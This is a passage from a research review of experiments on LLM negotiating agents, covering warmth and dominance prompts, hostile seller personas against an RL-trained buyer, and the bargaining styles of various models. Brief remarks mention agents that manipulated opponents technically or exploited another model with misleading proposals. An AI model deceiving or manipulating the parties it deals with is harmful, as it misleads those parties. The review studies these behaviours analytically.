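Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether the effects of warmth and dominance depend on each other by adding a warmth × dominance term to the regressions. This term should be positive if, for example, dominance helped only agents that were also warm. They report no meaningful interaction. Of the 24 estimates for negotiation outcomes, only the one for joint value in completed job contracts is significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance.

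This is only weak evidence that the effects of warmth and dominance are additive. In the chair game, the best estimate is that the overall gain from dominance was half as large at a warmth of 100 as at a warmth of 0, but the margin of error is wide enough that the gain could have been the same at both levels, or there could have been no gain at 100.

### The ruthless agent and the therapist

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) contrasts two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal", modeled on Donald Trump's book, had instructions to make extreme demands, lie, issue ultimatums and use personal attacks. Its opponents routinely walked away, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value for itself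 and creating value for both sides.

Vaccaro and colleagues also publish two other prompts that show the remaining combinations of traits. The payoffs below are what the regressions predict for prompts with these scores, not what the agents actually earned:

| Agent | Warmth | Dominance | Chair | Job contract | Rental contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | $30 | 1,699 | 2,054 |
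| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | $26 | 1,665 | 2,075 |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | $25 | 1,495 | 1,619 |
| Loser | 0 | 0 | $19 | 1,443 | 1,652 |

In the chair game, a purely warm agent and a purely dominant one should earn about the same, and an agent with both traits should do better than either. In the rental game, warmth accounts for almost all of the difference.

The published transcripts suggest that prices were at least as important as manners. As the seller of the chair, The Art of the Deal opened at $150, mocked the buyer's offers and never went below $140. The buyer could get a similar chair for $120, so it would have had good reason to leave even if the seller had been polite. The seller had also refused an earlier offer of $125, which the buyer made by mistake and which would have given the seller $85, more than the whole surplus.

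Therapist 2.0 also opened at $150. It then praised the buyer's living room plans while lowering its price to $135, $130, $128 and finally $126 with a small cushion included. The buyer accepted, although it had already mentioned that the store's chair cost $120. This approach worked very well here, but it depended on an opponent that would overpay.

Mr. Nice Guy met a buyer that mentioned the same $120 alternative. But Mr. Nice Guy had opened at only $100, and it accepted $80 as a gesture of goodwill, which gave it exactly half the surplus. All three sellers had the same alternative, and the two warm ones got very different prices because one of them opened high and conceded slowly.

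Agents other than the buyer that overpaid also accepted bad deals. In the used-table game, the average payoff from a deal was about $50 per side, so the surplus was about $100. If every price had been between the two sides' alternatives, the standard deviation of the payoffs could have been at most $50. It was about $63, so some agents must have accepted deals that were worse than their alternatives, as many buyers and sellers did in the experiment by Jeon and colleagues.

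### Tone and offers

The transcripts are only examples, and Vaccaro and colleagues do not report how opening offers or concessions varied with the two traits. They measured eight features of the agents' language. Warm agents expressed more gratitude, asked more questions and wrote more positively and at greater length. Dominant agents expressed less gratitude, and an extra 50 points of dominance made a conversation about two messages longer. None of these features measures the prices agents proposed, so they can't show whether the warm agents got more deals because of their tone or because they asked for less.

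Anthropic's Project Deal provides some evidence from a different setting. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Some employees had asked for a friendly agent and others for one that would negotiate hard. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, these instructions made little difference. Aggressive sellers got higher prices, but only because they asked for more at the start. The instructions may not have caused those higher opening prices either, since Claude had asked the employees beforehand what price they wanted.

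### What the opponents gained

An agent gained more from having a warm opponent than from being warm itself. Vaccaro and colleagues added the opponent's scores to the regressions, which gives these effects on an agent's overall payoff:

| Game | 50 more points of own warmth | 50 more points of opponent's warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | +$13.50 |
| Chair | +$3 | +$4.50 |
| Job contract | +112 points | +149 points |
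| Rental contract | +228 points | +325 points |

Both sides benefit when an agent's warmth prevents an impasse, and the opponent also gets somewhat better terms. Dominance in the chair game was closer to a transfer from the opponent to the agent. Fifty more points of dominance earned an agent $3 more per negotiation and cost its opponent about $2.50.

The opponents also rated each negotiation on a standard questionnaire about fairness, satisfaction and the relationship. Warm agents received higher ratings overall, but mostly because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, an extra 50 points of warmth raised the rating by less than 0.03, from an average of about 5.7, so there is little sign that warmth itself improved the ratings.

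Vaccaro and colleagues compare their results to the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. "Nice" programs, meaning those that never defected first, did best. The reason must be different here, because Axelrod's programs could reward or punish each other in later rounds, while these agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. Niceness in Axelrod's tournaments was also a rule about moves, whereas an agent in this tournament can be warm while bargaining very hard.

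The regressions, like those of Kwon and colleagues, enter the two sides' traits as separate terms, so they do not test whether dominance helps more against a soft opponent than against a tough one. The tournament is unusually well suited to this test because it includes every pairing of hundreds of prompts. Vaccaro and Curhan treat the question as open. They note that interpersonal theory predicts that dominance invites submission, which would make a dominant agent do best against opponents that readily give way.

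### Did warmth cause the additional deals?

Participants in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament chose how warm to make their prompts, so warmth was not randomly assigned. They also decided how long each prompt was, how clearly it explained the task and what bargaining advice it included. The regressions adjust only for dominance, so if people who wrote warm prompts also tended to write better ones, warmth would appear to help even if it had no effect.

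The agent called Loser is an extreme example. It scores 0 for warmth, and its whole prompt is "Be the worst negotiator possible". As a seller, it asked $200 for the chair and refused to lower the price. Its failures count as evidence against cold prompts, even though it was told to negotiate badly. The instruction to forget everything about negotiation probably made this problem worse, because an agent whose prompt described only an attitude had no other advice to follow. Good advice could also bias the comparison the other way, by making the attitude in a cold but careful prompt look more effective than it is. Some of the agents that claimed the most value relied on technical manipulation of their opponents, which is not an effect of persona.

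One weakness of the ratings is that they are based on what the prompts emphasize, which may differ from how the agents behave. GPT-4.5 gave Loser a dominance score of 0 because its prompt doesn't mention assertiveness, but in the published negotiation Loser was as stubborn as The Art of the Deal.

One of the researchers independently scored a random fifth of the prompts to check GPT-4.5's ratings. Agreement was good, with intraclass correlations of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect. Random errors in the ratings would generally make the effects look smaller than they are. A systematic error would be more serious. For example, GPT-4.5 might give higher warmth scores to prompts that are more thoughtful but no warmer, and a single human rater could make the same mistake.

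The causal claim is still plausible because warmth was associated with more deals in all four games and under two sets of prompts. Noh and Chang, who wrote and assigned their agents' personas, found a similar pattern. Disagreeable agents did best in completed deals but worse once impasses were counted. In NegotiationArena, GPT-4 prompted to be cunning also won many games without raising its average payoff.

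It is much less certain that warmth would help other models as much. Both sides in the tournament always ran on GPT-4o-mini, which closed only about half of the feasible deals in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, while stronger models closed nearly all. If a model closes 99% of its talks over the chair and gains an average of $40 per deal, warmth would add only about 40 cents per negotiation even if it prevented every remaining impasse. Dominance would add about ten times as much if it still raised the gain by $4 per deal, as it did in the tournament. In the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, nine in ten talks succeeded and the cooperative agents earned less than the default ones, which fits this reasoning.

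Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side might stay even if the other treats it badly. This is reasonable, but the agents in the tournament didn't always stay when their alternatives were poor. In the contract games, a typical deal was worth four or five times as much to each side as an impasse, and about a third of the talks still failed.

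A cleaner experiment would take one competent prompt and change only its warmth or dominance. Vaccaro and Curhan propose setting both traits to chosen levels, such as 50 out of 100, and using questionnaires and human ratings to check that the agents behave as intended. They caution that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the results may depend on the model. They also suggest changing an agent's style partway through a negotiation, for example by starting warm to build trust and becoming more dominant to settle the terms.

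## Stubborn seller personas against a buyer trained to bargain

In nearly all the experiments so far, the opponent was a general-purpose chat model that had not been trained to bargain. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (April 2026), Liu and colleagues trained a buyer on thousands of negotiations and tested it against sellers with hostile personas. A seller told to refuse almost every offer lost more than half its deals with this buyer but still earned more overall than the default seller. Against buyers without this training, a seller with the same persona earned almost nothing.

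### How the buyer learned

The buyer was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters. The seller was a copy of the same model and did not change during training. They bargained over products from a set of 930 Amazon price records, 802 for training and 128 for testing. Both sides saw the list price, but only the seller knew the cost and only the buyer knew the budget. The buyer made the first offer, and they had six rounds to agree. The software blocked any sale below cost, so the buyer couldn't learn to win by tricking the seller into a loss.

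Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its higher-scoring behavior more likely. If the buyer has budget *b*, the seller has cost *s* and they agree on a price *p*, the buyer's score is

reward = (*b* − *p*) / |*b* − *s*|.

When a good deal is possible, the buyer's score is its share of the surplus, which is 1 if it pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it pays its whole budget. An impasse also scores 0. For some products the cost is above the budget, so any deal scores below zero and the buyer should walk away. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a score of −1.

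In each training step, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products. The training method compared the eight attempts at each product and reinforced the ones that scored above their average. After 60 steps, the buyer had completed about 30,000 negotiations.

The untrained buyer tended to open close to its budget. In the first 12 training steps it learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose. Between steps 12 and 20 its offers were too low, and the seller refused so often that the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and the deal rate recovered. From about step 30 its opening offers fell again, but the deal rate stayed near 90%.

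Liu and colleagues attribute this last phase to better persuasion. But they don't test the buyer's words separately from its offers, and in the example they print, the offers seem to matter more. The product is a cologne with a list price of $70 and a cost to the seller of $23.24, and the buyer's budget is $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer offered its entire $56, which the seller accepted. The trained buyer opened at $10. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30, and they settled at $30 two offers later. That gave the buyer $26 of the $32.76 surplus, or 79%. Its messages were short and polite, though it bluffed that it could go no higher than $30.

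Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found a similar change in a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters. After training, 78% of the opening offers it made as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3% before.

### Results against the default seller

The default seller had instructions to get as high a price as possible but no persona. Liu and colleagues tested several buyers against it on the 128 held-out products. In the table below, the buyer's share counts only completed deals, while the reward averages over every negotiation and includes the penalties:

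| Buyer | Deal rate | Buyer's share of the surplus | Reward | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 92% | 84% | 0.77 | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 0.40 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91% | 37% | 0.34 | 0.2% |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 73% | 24% | 0.01 | 10.4% |

The last column is the share of negotiations that ended because the buyer offered more than its budget. The penalties for these offers explain much of the untrained buyer's very low reward. The three best buyers may all have stopped near 92% because no good deal was possible for the remaining products.

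The trained buyer therefore took nearly twice as large a share as GPT-5.4 without losing deals. Part of this advantage came from having practiced against the same seller. The seller also conceded easily. In the cologne example, it answered an opening offer of $10 by asking for $40 less than the list price.

### Three hostile personas

Liu and colleagues then added one paragraph to the seller's prompt. The begging seller had to act extremely sad and desperate and plead for a better deal at every turn. The insulting seller had to intimidate the buyer with insults, threats and harsh language. The unyielding seller had to praise its own position, "refuse almost every offer" and hold firm until it got the maximum for itself.

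The begging and insulting prompts mostly describe a way of talking, while the unyielding prompt mainly affects which offers the seller accepts. The insulting prompt isolates the effect of insults better than NegotiationArena's cunning prompt, which also encourages deception.

These are the results against the trained buyer, with payoffs as fractions of the surplus:

| Seller | Deal rate | Buyer's share in deals | Buyer's overall payoff | Seller's overall payoff | Change for the seller |
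|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 92% | 84% | 0.77 | 0.15 | – |
| Begging | 77% | 91% | 0.70 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| Insulting | 73% | 68% | 0.50 | 0.23 | +0.08 |
| Unyielding | 40% | 33% | 0.13 | 0.27 | +0.12 |

The buyer's shares in the last three rows differ from the published figures of 70%, 50% and 13%. Liu and colleagues define this share as an average over completed deals, but those three published figures must include failed talks. If the buyer had closed 40% of its talks with the unyielding seller and taken 13% of the surplus each time, its reward would have been about 0.05 at most, but the reported reward is 0.117. Dividing each published figure by the deal rate gives the buyer's share per deal, and subtracting that figure from the deal rate gives the seller's overall payoff.

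The unyielding persona raised the seller's payoff by about 80%, and with 512 negotiations per persona, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The seller took two-thirds of the surplus in each deal, up from about a sixth. It closed 40% of its negotiations, and at that share of the surplus it needed to close only 22% to match the default seller's payoff.

For every $100 of surplus, the persona earned the seller about $12 more and cost the buyer about $64. The $52 difference was lost in failed talks.

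The insulting seller also did better than the default one, even though its prompt never mentions prices. It may have refused more offers to fit its character, but Liu and colleagues don't report the sellers' offers, so the effect of the insults alone is unknown.

Begging lowered both the deal rate and the seller's share of each deal, although it had worked against GPT-4 in NegotiationArena. The trained buyer's score depended only on the price, so a plea gave it no incentive to concede.

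Liu and colleagues suggest that general-purpose buyers, by contrast, show "artificial empathy" toward a begging seller. Their figures give little support for this, because the begging seller earned no more from GPT-5.4 than the default seller did. GPT-5.4's reward was 0.40 against the default seller and 0.38 against the begging one, and its deal rate fell from 92% to 89%.

### The same persona against other buyers

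The unyielding persona had the opposite effect on the seller's payoff when the buyer had no bargaining training. A seller can't earn more than the whole surplus in each deal, so its deal rate is also an upper limit on its overall payoff:

| Buyer | Default seller's overall payoff | Unyielding seller's deal rate | Offers above budget to the unyielding seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3 | 0.15 | 40% | 1% |
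| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.52 | 7% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.57 | 8% | 5% |
| Untrained Qwen3 | 0.56 | 0.8% | 37% |

Against GPT-5.4, the default seller earned about half the surplus, and the unyielding seller could have earned at most 7%. The insulting persona also lowered the seller's payoff, from 0.52 to about 0.40. The 0.40 estimate is less certain because Liu and colleagues report two rewards for GPT-5.4 against the insulting seller, 0.126 and 0.227, and it uses the second.

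In this experiment, stubbornness helped the seller only against the toughest buyer, mainly because the default seller did so badly against that buyer. On the scale of the soft-and-tough model, where the surplus is 20, the default seller got only 3 from the trained buyer, and the unyielding seller got a little over 5. Against GPT-5.4, the default seller got more than 10 by yielding, so a stubborn seller had much more to lose. Even if the stubborn seller had taken the entire surplus in every deal, it would have needed to close 52% of its talks to match the default seller.

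When the buyer concedes too easily, a seller persona's measured success can also depend heavily on how the game scores offers above the buyer's budget. The untrained buyer made such offers in 37% of its negotiations with the unyielding seller, and the software treated them as failures. The sale game of Jeon and colleagues apparently counted them as sales, which raised the competitive sellers' average price.

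The reason the trained buyer closed 40% of its talks with the unyielding seller, while GPT-5.4 closed 7%, is less clear. GPT-5.4 usually left sellers more of the surplus, so stinginess can't explain its failures. The trained buyer had probably learned what sort of bidding the model playing this seller accepts. When GPT-5.4 played the seller with no persona, the trained buyer reached a deal 75% of the time, compared with 85% to 93% for the general-purpose buyers, so it was not better at closing deals in general.

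In those talks, the GPT-5.4 seller, which had no persona, earned about 0.34 of the surplus overall, compared with 0.27 for the less capable Qwen3 seller told to be unyielding. The buyer also did better against GPT-5.4, earning 0.41 instead of 0.13.

All the persona results come from one seller model, one wording per persona and one type of sale, in which the seller offers a single product with a visible list price. The buyer had also trained for exactly this task. A different seller model might follow the unyielding prompt less strictly, as some simulated trucking companies did when they ignored instructions to walk away. It might also follow the prompt so strictly that it never closes a deal.

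### A seller trained to hold firm

The trained buyer also conceded to a seller that had learned through practice to hold firm. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a single seller with one item against three copies of this buyer. The buyers had low, medium and high budgets, which the seller couldn't see. The seller could send up to seven messages in total, with no more than three to any one buyer. Its score was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price.

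GPT-5.1 with high reasoning reached a deal 68% of the time and captured 18% of that gap per deal. A Qwen3 seller trained against these buyers reached a deal 83% of the time and captured 70%. In one printed negotiation, the item cost the seller $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. The trained seller told each buyer in turn that it wouldn't go below the list price. The buyer with the highest budget raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted.

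This seller's messages were blunt but not hostile. It held its price until it found out which buyer would pay more, then accepted less than it had demanded. The unyielding persona includes holding the price but discourages settling for less. The comparison isn't exact, since a seller with three buyers risks less by refusing one, and this seller had also practiced against these buyers.

Against five buyers taken from different stages of training, the same trained seller captured 77% of the gap per deal but reached a deal only 71% of the time. As the seller, GPT-5.1 captured 42% and reached a deal 95% of the time. The trained seller still earned more overall, 0.54 to 0.40. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later extended the setting to several products. Both follow-ups used buyers from different stages of training and gave none of them a persona.

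### Opponents that walk away

The unyielding persona profited because the trained buyer kept bargaining with it. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) tested a greedy persona against an agent that would walk away. The two sides divided camping supplies worth different numbers of points to each. The ASTRA agent combined GPT-4o with a program that calculates good offers from an estimate of what the other side values. It left if its partner made no concession for three turns in a row, or if the partner twice offered less than the agent's fallback after a warning.

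The partner was GPT-4o with a greedy persona, a fair one or none, and each version played 100 times:

| Partner's persona | Talks the agent left | Partner's score in deals | Partner's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 14.50 | 12.98 |
| Fair | 35% | 13.92 | 10.80 |
| Greedy | 85% | 16.20 | 6.68 |

The greedy partner scored 1.7 points more than the default partner in completed deals but only about half as much overall. The averages imply that each side received 5 points when talks failed. With 16.2 points per deal and 5 per failure, the greedy partner would have had to close 71% of its talks to match the default partner's overall average of 12.98, but it closed 15%. The ASTRA agent averaged 24.3 points per deal against both partners, so greed apparently won no concessions from it.

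The walk-away rule almost guarantees this result, because it penalizes any partner that stops conceding. It even penalized the fair persona, which made the partner insist on its own idea of an even split. The rule also hurt the ASTRA agent, whose overall score fell from 21.2 against the default partner to 7.9 against the greedy one. If many opponents were greedy, an agent with this rule would walk away most of the time.

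Training doesn't always make an agent more willing to leave a negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first imitated example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their deal rates. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the deal rates but lost part of the gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. An agent that completed both stages could be easier for a tough persona to exploit than one that completed only the first.

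Information about its opponent doesn't necessarily help an agent either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this information and used it in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably get better deals. The informed side often made the concessions that brought it less in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. A buyer told that it faces a hardliner might therefore still agree to a higher price after an extreme opening offer. None of these studies tried the simplest test, adding a warning about hard bargainers to the buyer's prompt.

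Retaliation may be a better defense when the same agents meet repeatedly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), an agent trained only to increase its own reward learned to exploit OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in the game Trust-and-Split, partly through misleading proposals that the larger model accepted. The researchers then trained a new selfish agent against an opponent that had learned to play roughly tit-for-tat. The new agent found no way to exploit this opponent and learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned it more.

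## Firm bargaining by models given no persona

Several recent models bargain hard without being told to be greedy or aggressive. They open high, concede slowly or in well-judged steps, and still reach a deal in more than 90% of negotiations. Few of the tough personas reached deals that often. A tough persona also has less room to help when the model already bargains firmly by default.

### What self-play hid in LAMEN

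Davidson and colleagues ran LAMEN, an early set of negotiation games, on models from 2023 without giving them aggressive personas. Two agents had ten rounds to settle one or two issues, such as the monthly rent in a rental agreement. Each agent received a payoff between 0 and 1 if they agreed on every issue, and zero otherwise.

Some of the issues were compatible, meaning that both sides wanted the same thing, as when two cheese lovers decide how much cheese to put on a pizza. When GPT-4 played against itself over a single compatible issue, its payoff in agreed games was a near-perfect 0.99, compared with 0.78 for GPT-3.5. But it reached agreement in only 58% of those games. Across all self-play games, GPT-4 reached agreement in only 28%, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Anthropic's Claude 2.

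GPT-4's low agreement rate seems to reflect trouble with complicated deals more than a refusal to give way. Its games lasted 9.6 rounds on average, so most must have run to the limit or close to it. Two copies of GPT-4 agreed 75% of the time on a single distributive issue, where toughness should reduce agreement most. The rate fell to 35% with two distributive issues, and to 5% when the agents also cared about those issues to different degrees. These estimates are rough, because high costs limited GPT-4 to about 15 runs per game.

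The models changed places when they bargained with one another. These are the cross-play results for games with a single distributive issue:

| Model | Deal rate | Payoff when a deal is made | Overall payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 59% | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Cohere's Command | 52% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Google's chat-bison | 49% | 0.45 | 0.22 |

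Self-play hides these differences because every model's payoff per deal is then 0.50. A model that accepts any first offer closes every deal with a copy of itself and averages half the surplus, which looks ideal, but an opponent that asks for 90% will get it. A model that always demands 90% looks useless in self-play because it never reaches a deal with its copy, yet it would do extremely well against the first model.

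GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 in these games, but researchers need the offers as well as the payoffs to tell whether its opening demands were higher or its later concessions were smaller.

### Opening high and conceding to close

Bergemann and colleagues recorded every offer in a tournament of 15,000 negotiations, in which five models each played buyer and seller against all five. The agents had no persona, although they all received the same advice to open aggressively and pace their concessions. The results below cover the items for which a good deal existed:

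| Model | Seller's share in deals | Seller's deal rate | Buyer's share in deals | Buyer's deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6% | about 92% | 35.1% | about 94% |

The shares count only deals that left neither side worse off, so opponents who bought or sold at a loss don't inflate them. Sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing, probably in part because they always named the first price.

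As a seller, o3 had both the largest share and the highest deal rate. It opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its cost each round, compared with 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These two numbers work together. If a seller with cost *s* opens at *a* times its cost and gives up a fraction *c* of the remaining gap each time, its price after *t* concessions is

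*s* + (*a* − 1) × *s* × (1 − *c*)^*t*.

For a cost of 40, the two styles produce these asking prices:

| | Opens at 3.04 × cost, concedes 55% | Opens at 2.1 × cost, concedes 43% |
|---|---|---|
| Opening price | 122 | 84 |
| After one concession | 77 | 65 |
| After two | 57 | 54 |
| After three | 47 | 48 |

The first seller makes much bigger concessions, but its price is still higher after two of them. A buyer who judges sellers by how far they lower their price would think it generous. Real sellers don't concede at a constant rate, so this is only a rough sketch of how o3 could take more and lose fewer deals.

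o3's fast concession rate is partly a result of its high opening. To settle at 55, a seller that opens at 122 has to give up 82% of its gap, while one that opens at 84 has to give up 66%. The concession rates also exclude failed talks, so they miss cases where a seller refused to move and lost the deal.

Gemini 2.5 Pro held its price more firmly and had the lowest seller deal rate. Closing as many deals as o3 on the same terms would have raised its overall payoff only from 66.6% of the surplus to 69.4%. GPT-4.1 opened at about the same multiple of its cost and closed more deals, but averaged only 54.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have matched that average with a deal rate of just 76%.

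All five buyers answered the seller's first price with an offer 34% to 40% below it, but they differed in how quickly they conceded afterward. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining room in each round, while o3 gave up 47%. Flash got the worst terms. It also lost the most deals because, despite its quick concessions, it tended to leave early.

### When two firm models meet

In the soft-and-tough model, toughness stops being an advantage when too many opponents are also tough, because two tough agents deadlock. The tournament shows no sign of this with o3. As a buyer, o3 closed an average of 98.0% of its talks across five opponents, including another copy of itself, so its failure rates add up to 10 percentage points. Even if all the failures came from games against itself, two copies of o3 would still have agreed 90% of the time.

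Firm buyers also did better against an o3 seller. An o3 buyer kept 32.3% of the surplus in its deals and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 11.6%, and the published mean implies that the other three averaged about 24%. Against the softer DeepSeek-V3 seller, an o3 buyer kept 61.8% and a DeepSeek-V3 buyer kept 48.5%. So o3's style did well against both soft and firm sellers, as the model predicts once tough agents settle most of their talks.

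This firmness hurt weaker opponents. On the 200 items for which no good deal existed, sellers facing an o3 buyer agreed to sell at a loss in 5% of talks overall. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its talks and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 sellers never did. Agents with tough personas gained from similar mistakes in the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, but here an agent with no persona caused them.

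Five models are too few to prove that o3's offers caused its success. It may be a more capable model that would also have done well with a lower opening. The models in the tournament had the same advice, but only o3 opened at three times its cost. A persona prompt that demands aggression may therefore raise one model's opening price far more than another's.

### Holding or conceding against a scripted opponent

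In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested every model against the same scripted opponents. They assigned each model only a reservation price and did not tell it how to bargain.

Each scripted opponent is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, and the model has to work out which. The script responds to concessions and to firmness separately:

- Opponents concede less to a model that has been conceding a lot. Suppose the model has recently given up 10% of the price range per turn. A conciliatory opponent in the mildest group then reduces its own next concession by 3 percentage points of its remaining room. An aggressive one in the harshest group reduces it by 26.
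- A model counts as rigid if its last concession was less than a tenth of the price range. Rigidity raises a conciliatory opponent's odds of accepting by about half in most groups. In the harshest group, it lowers an aggressive opponent's odds by 70%.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the thirteen models into five styles. *Anchor-and-hold* models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.1) open with a demanding price and concede slowly. *Anchor-and-concede* models (xAI's Grok 4.20 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro) open the same way but concede quickly. GLM-5.1 took an average of 5.0 rounds to finish when it made the first offer as the seller, while Doubao took 2.1 in the same role.

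The holders took 64% to 72% of the surplus in their deals, compared with 61% for Grok and 52% for Doubao. This comparison is partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues used the share of the surplus to help define the styles. The more interesting question is whether the holders' lead shrinks against hostile opponents. The table gives each model's overall share, with failed talks counted as zero, for ordinary negotiations in which a deal was possible:

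| Opponent group | Opus 4.7 (hold) | GLM-5.1 (hold) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (hold) | Grok 4.20 (concede) | Doubao (concede) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid: steady, with a revealing tone | 61% | 66% | 62% | 54% | 51% |
| Taciturn: steady, with a flat tone | 68% | 68% | 67% | 65% | 57% |
| Expressive: reactive, with a revealing tone | 65% | 66% | 62% | 57% | 49% |
| Strategic: reactive, with a flat tone | 65% | 69% | 69% | 61% | 56% |
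| Stochastic: erratic prices and tone | 69% | 73% | 68% | 64% | 52% |
| Adversarial: mostly aggressive, with a pressing tone | 58% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 100 negotiations and has a margin of error of about 5 points. All five models did worst or close to worst against the adversarial group, but the holders still led the two conceders by about 10 points on average, as they did against the other groups. In completed deals across the six groups, holders took between 60% and 78% of the surplus, and conceders took between 48% and 65%.

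The script makes holding at one price safer than it would be in many real negotiations. An opponent can walk away only in the second half of the talks, and only if the model's current offer is worse than the opponent's reservation price. A model that holds at any price the opponent could accept therefore risks little except running out of rounds. It would do much worse against the ASTRA agent, which left any partner that stopped conceding for three turns.

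Even so, firm sellers lost some deals. GLM-5.1 closed every feasible deal as a buyer but only 90.2% as a seller. It took about 78% of the surplus per deal as a seller, up from about 67% as a buyer, so its overall share still rose by 4 points. Claude Opus 4.7 had a better trade-off, since its deal rate fell only from 99.8% as a buyer to 96.5% as a seller, and its overall share rose by 11 points. Grok and Doubao, which conceded quickly in both roles, had almost the same results as buyers and sellers.

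Each model kept largely the same style against all six groups of opponents, although the script rewards firmness with some and penalizes it with others. The models may not have recognized the opponent's attitude. The ten with published figures identified it correctly only 39% to 46% of the time, while random guessing among the three options would be right about a third of the time. In effect, a persona prompt modifies a fixed bargaining style that the default agent already has.

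### Opening, conceding and closing

Transcripts from the same simulator show that a high opening can lead to very different results. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling an item that cost it 49.6 to a buyer whose limit was 82.6. It opened at 88, called the price fair, then dropped to 83 and later to 79, pointing out each concession. The buyer accepted 79, which gave the seller 89% of the surplus.

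In one negotiation, GPT-4o-mini was a seller with a cost of 30.9, facing a buyer who could pay up to 51.6. It opened at 90, received one counter-offer and ended the talks. Every deal it lost in the main tests ended with its own rejection. Its firmness did not win it good terms in the deals it did make either, as its share of the surplus was the smallest of the thirteen models.

A third example shows that a friendly tone can mislead. As a seller with a cost of 17.8, GPT-5.4 thanked the buyer repeatedly, lowered its price from 55 to 34.9 and then accepted 29.72. The buyer's limit was 29.7, so by the printed prices the seller took all of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues, however, present this as an accommodating style that captured almost none of it.

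An agent makes at least three separate choices: where to open, how much to concede in each round, and which final offer to accept. The results for o3 suggest that a seller can open with an extreme price and still be flexible about concessions and acceptance. A persona prompt tends to change all three together. The unyielding seller that faced the trained buyer was told to "refuse almost every offer", which makes the agent less willing to close but doesn't specify an opening price. The very uncooperative GPT-4o agents of Keluskar and colleagues still made concessions but almost never accepted an offer.

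A prompt can also help by correcting a choice that a model makes badly. GPT-4o-mini already opens high and gives up too soon, so telling it to be tougher would probably make it worse. Anything that kept it talking would help. Warm prompts may have raised deal rates in the MIT tournament, where every agent ran on this model, partly by countering its habit of giving up too soon.

### Patience as an alternative to a persona

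Researchers can also make an agent firmer by changing what it is told about the cost of waiting. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on an order quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. They varied the agents' patience but not their negotiating attitude.

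A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 represents each agent's patience. A deal reached in round *t* is worth δ^(*t* − 1) of its face value to the agent, so with δ = 0.4 a deal in the second round is worth 40% as much as the same deal in the first. Both agents knew both discount factors.

In the standard theory of alternating offers with no private information, a first proposer with discount factor δ₁ facing an opponent with δ₂ gets

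(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the surplus. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 53%. If the opponent's falls to 0.4, the proposer gets 94%, because the opponent loses so much by waiting that it should accept almost anything. If the proposer is the impatient one, with 0.4 against 0.9, it gets 16%.

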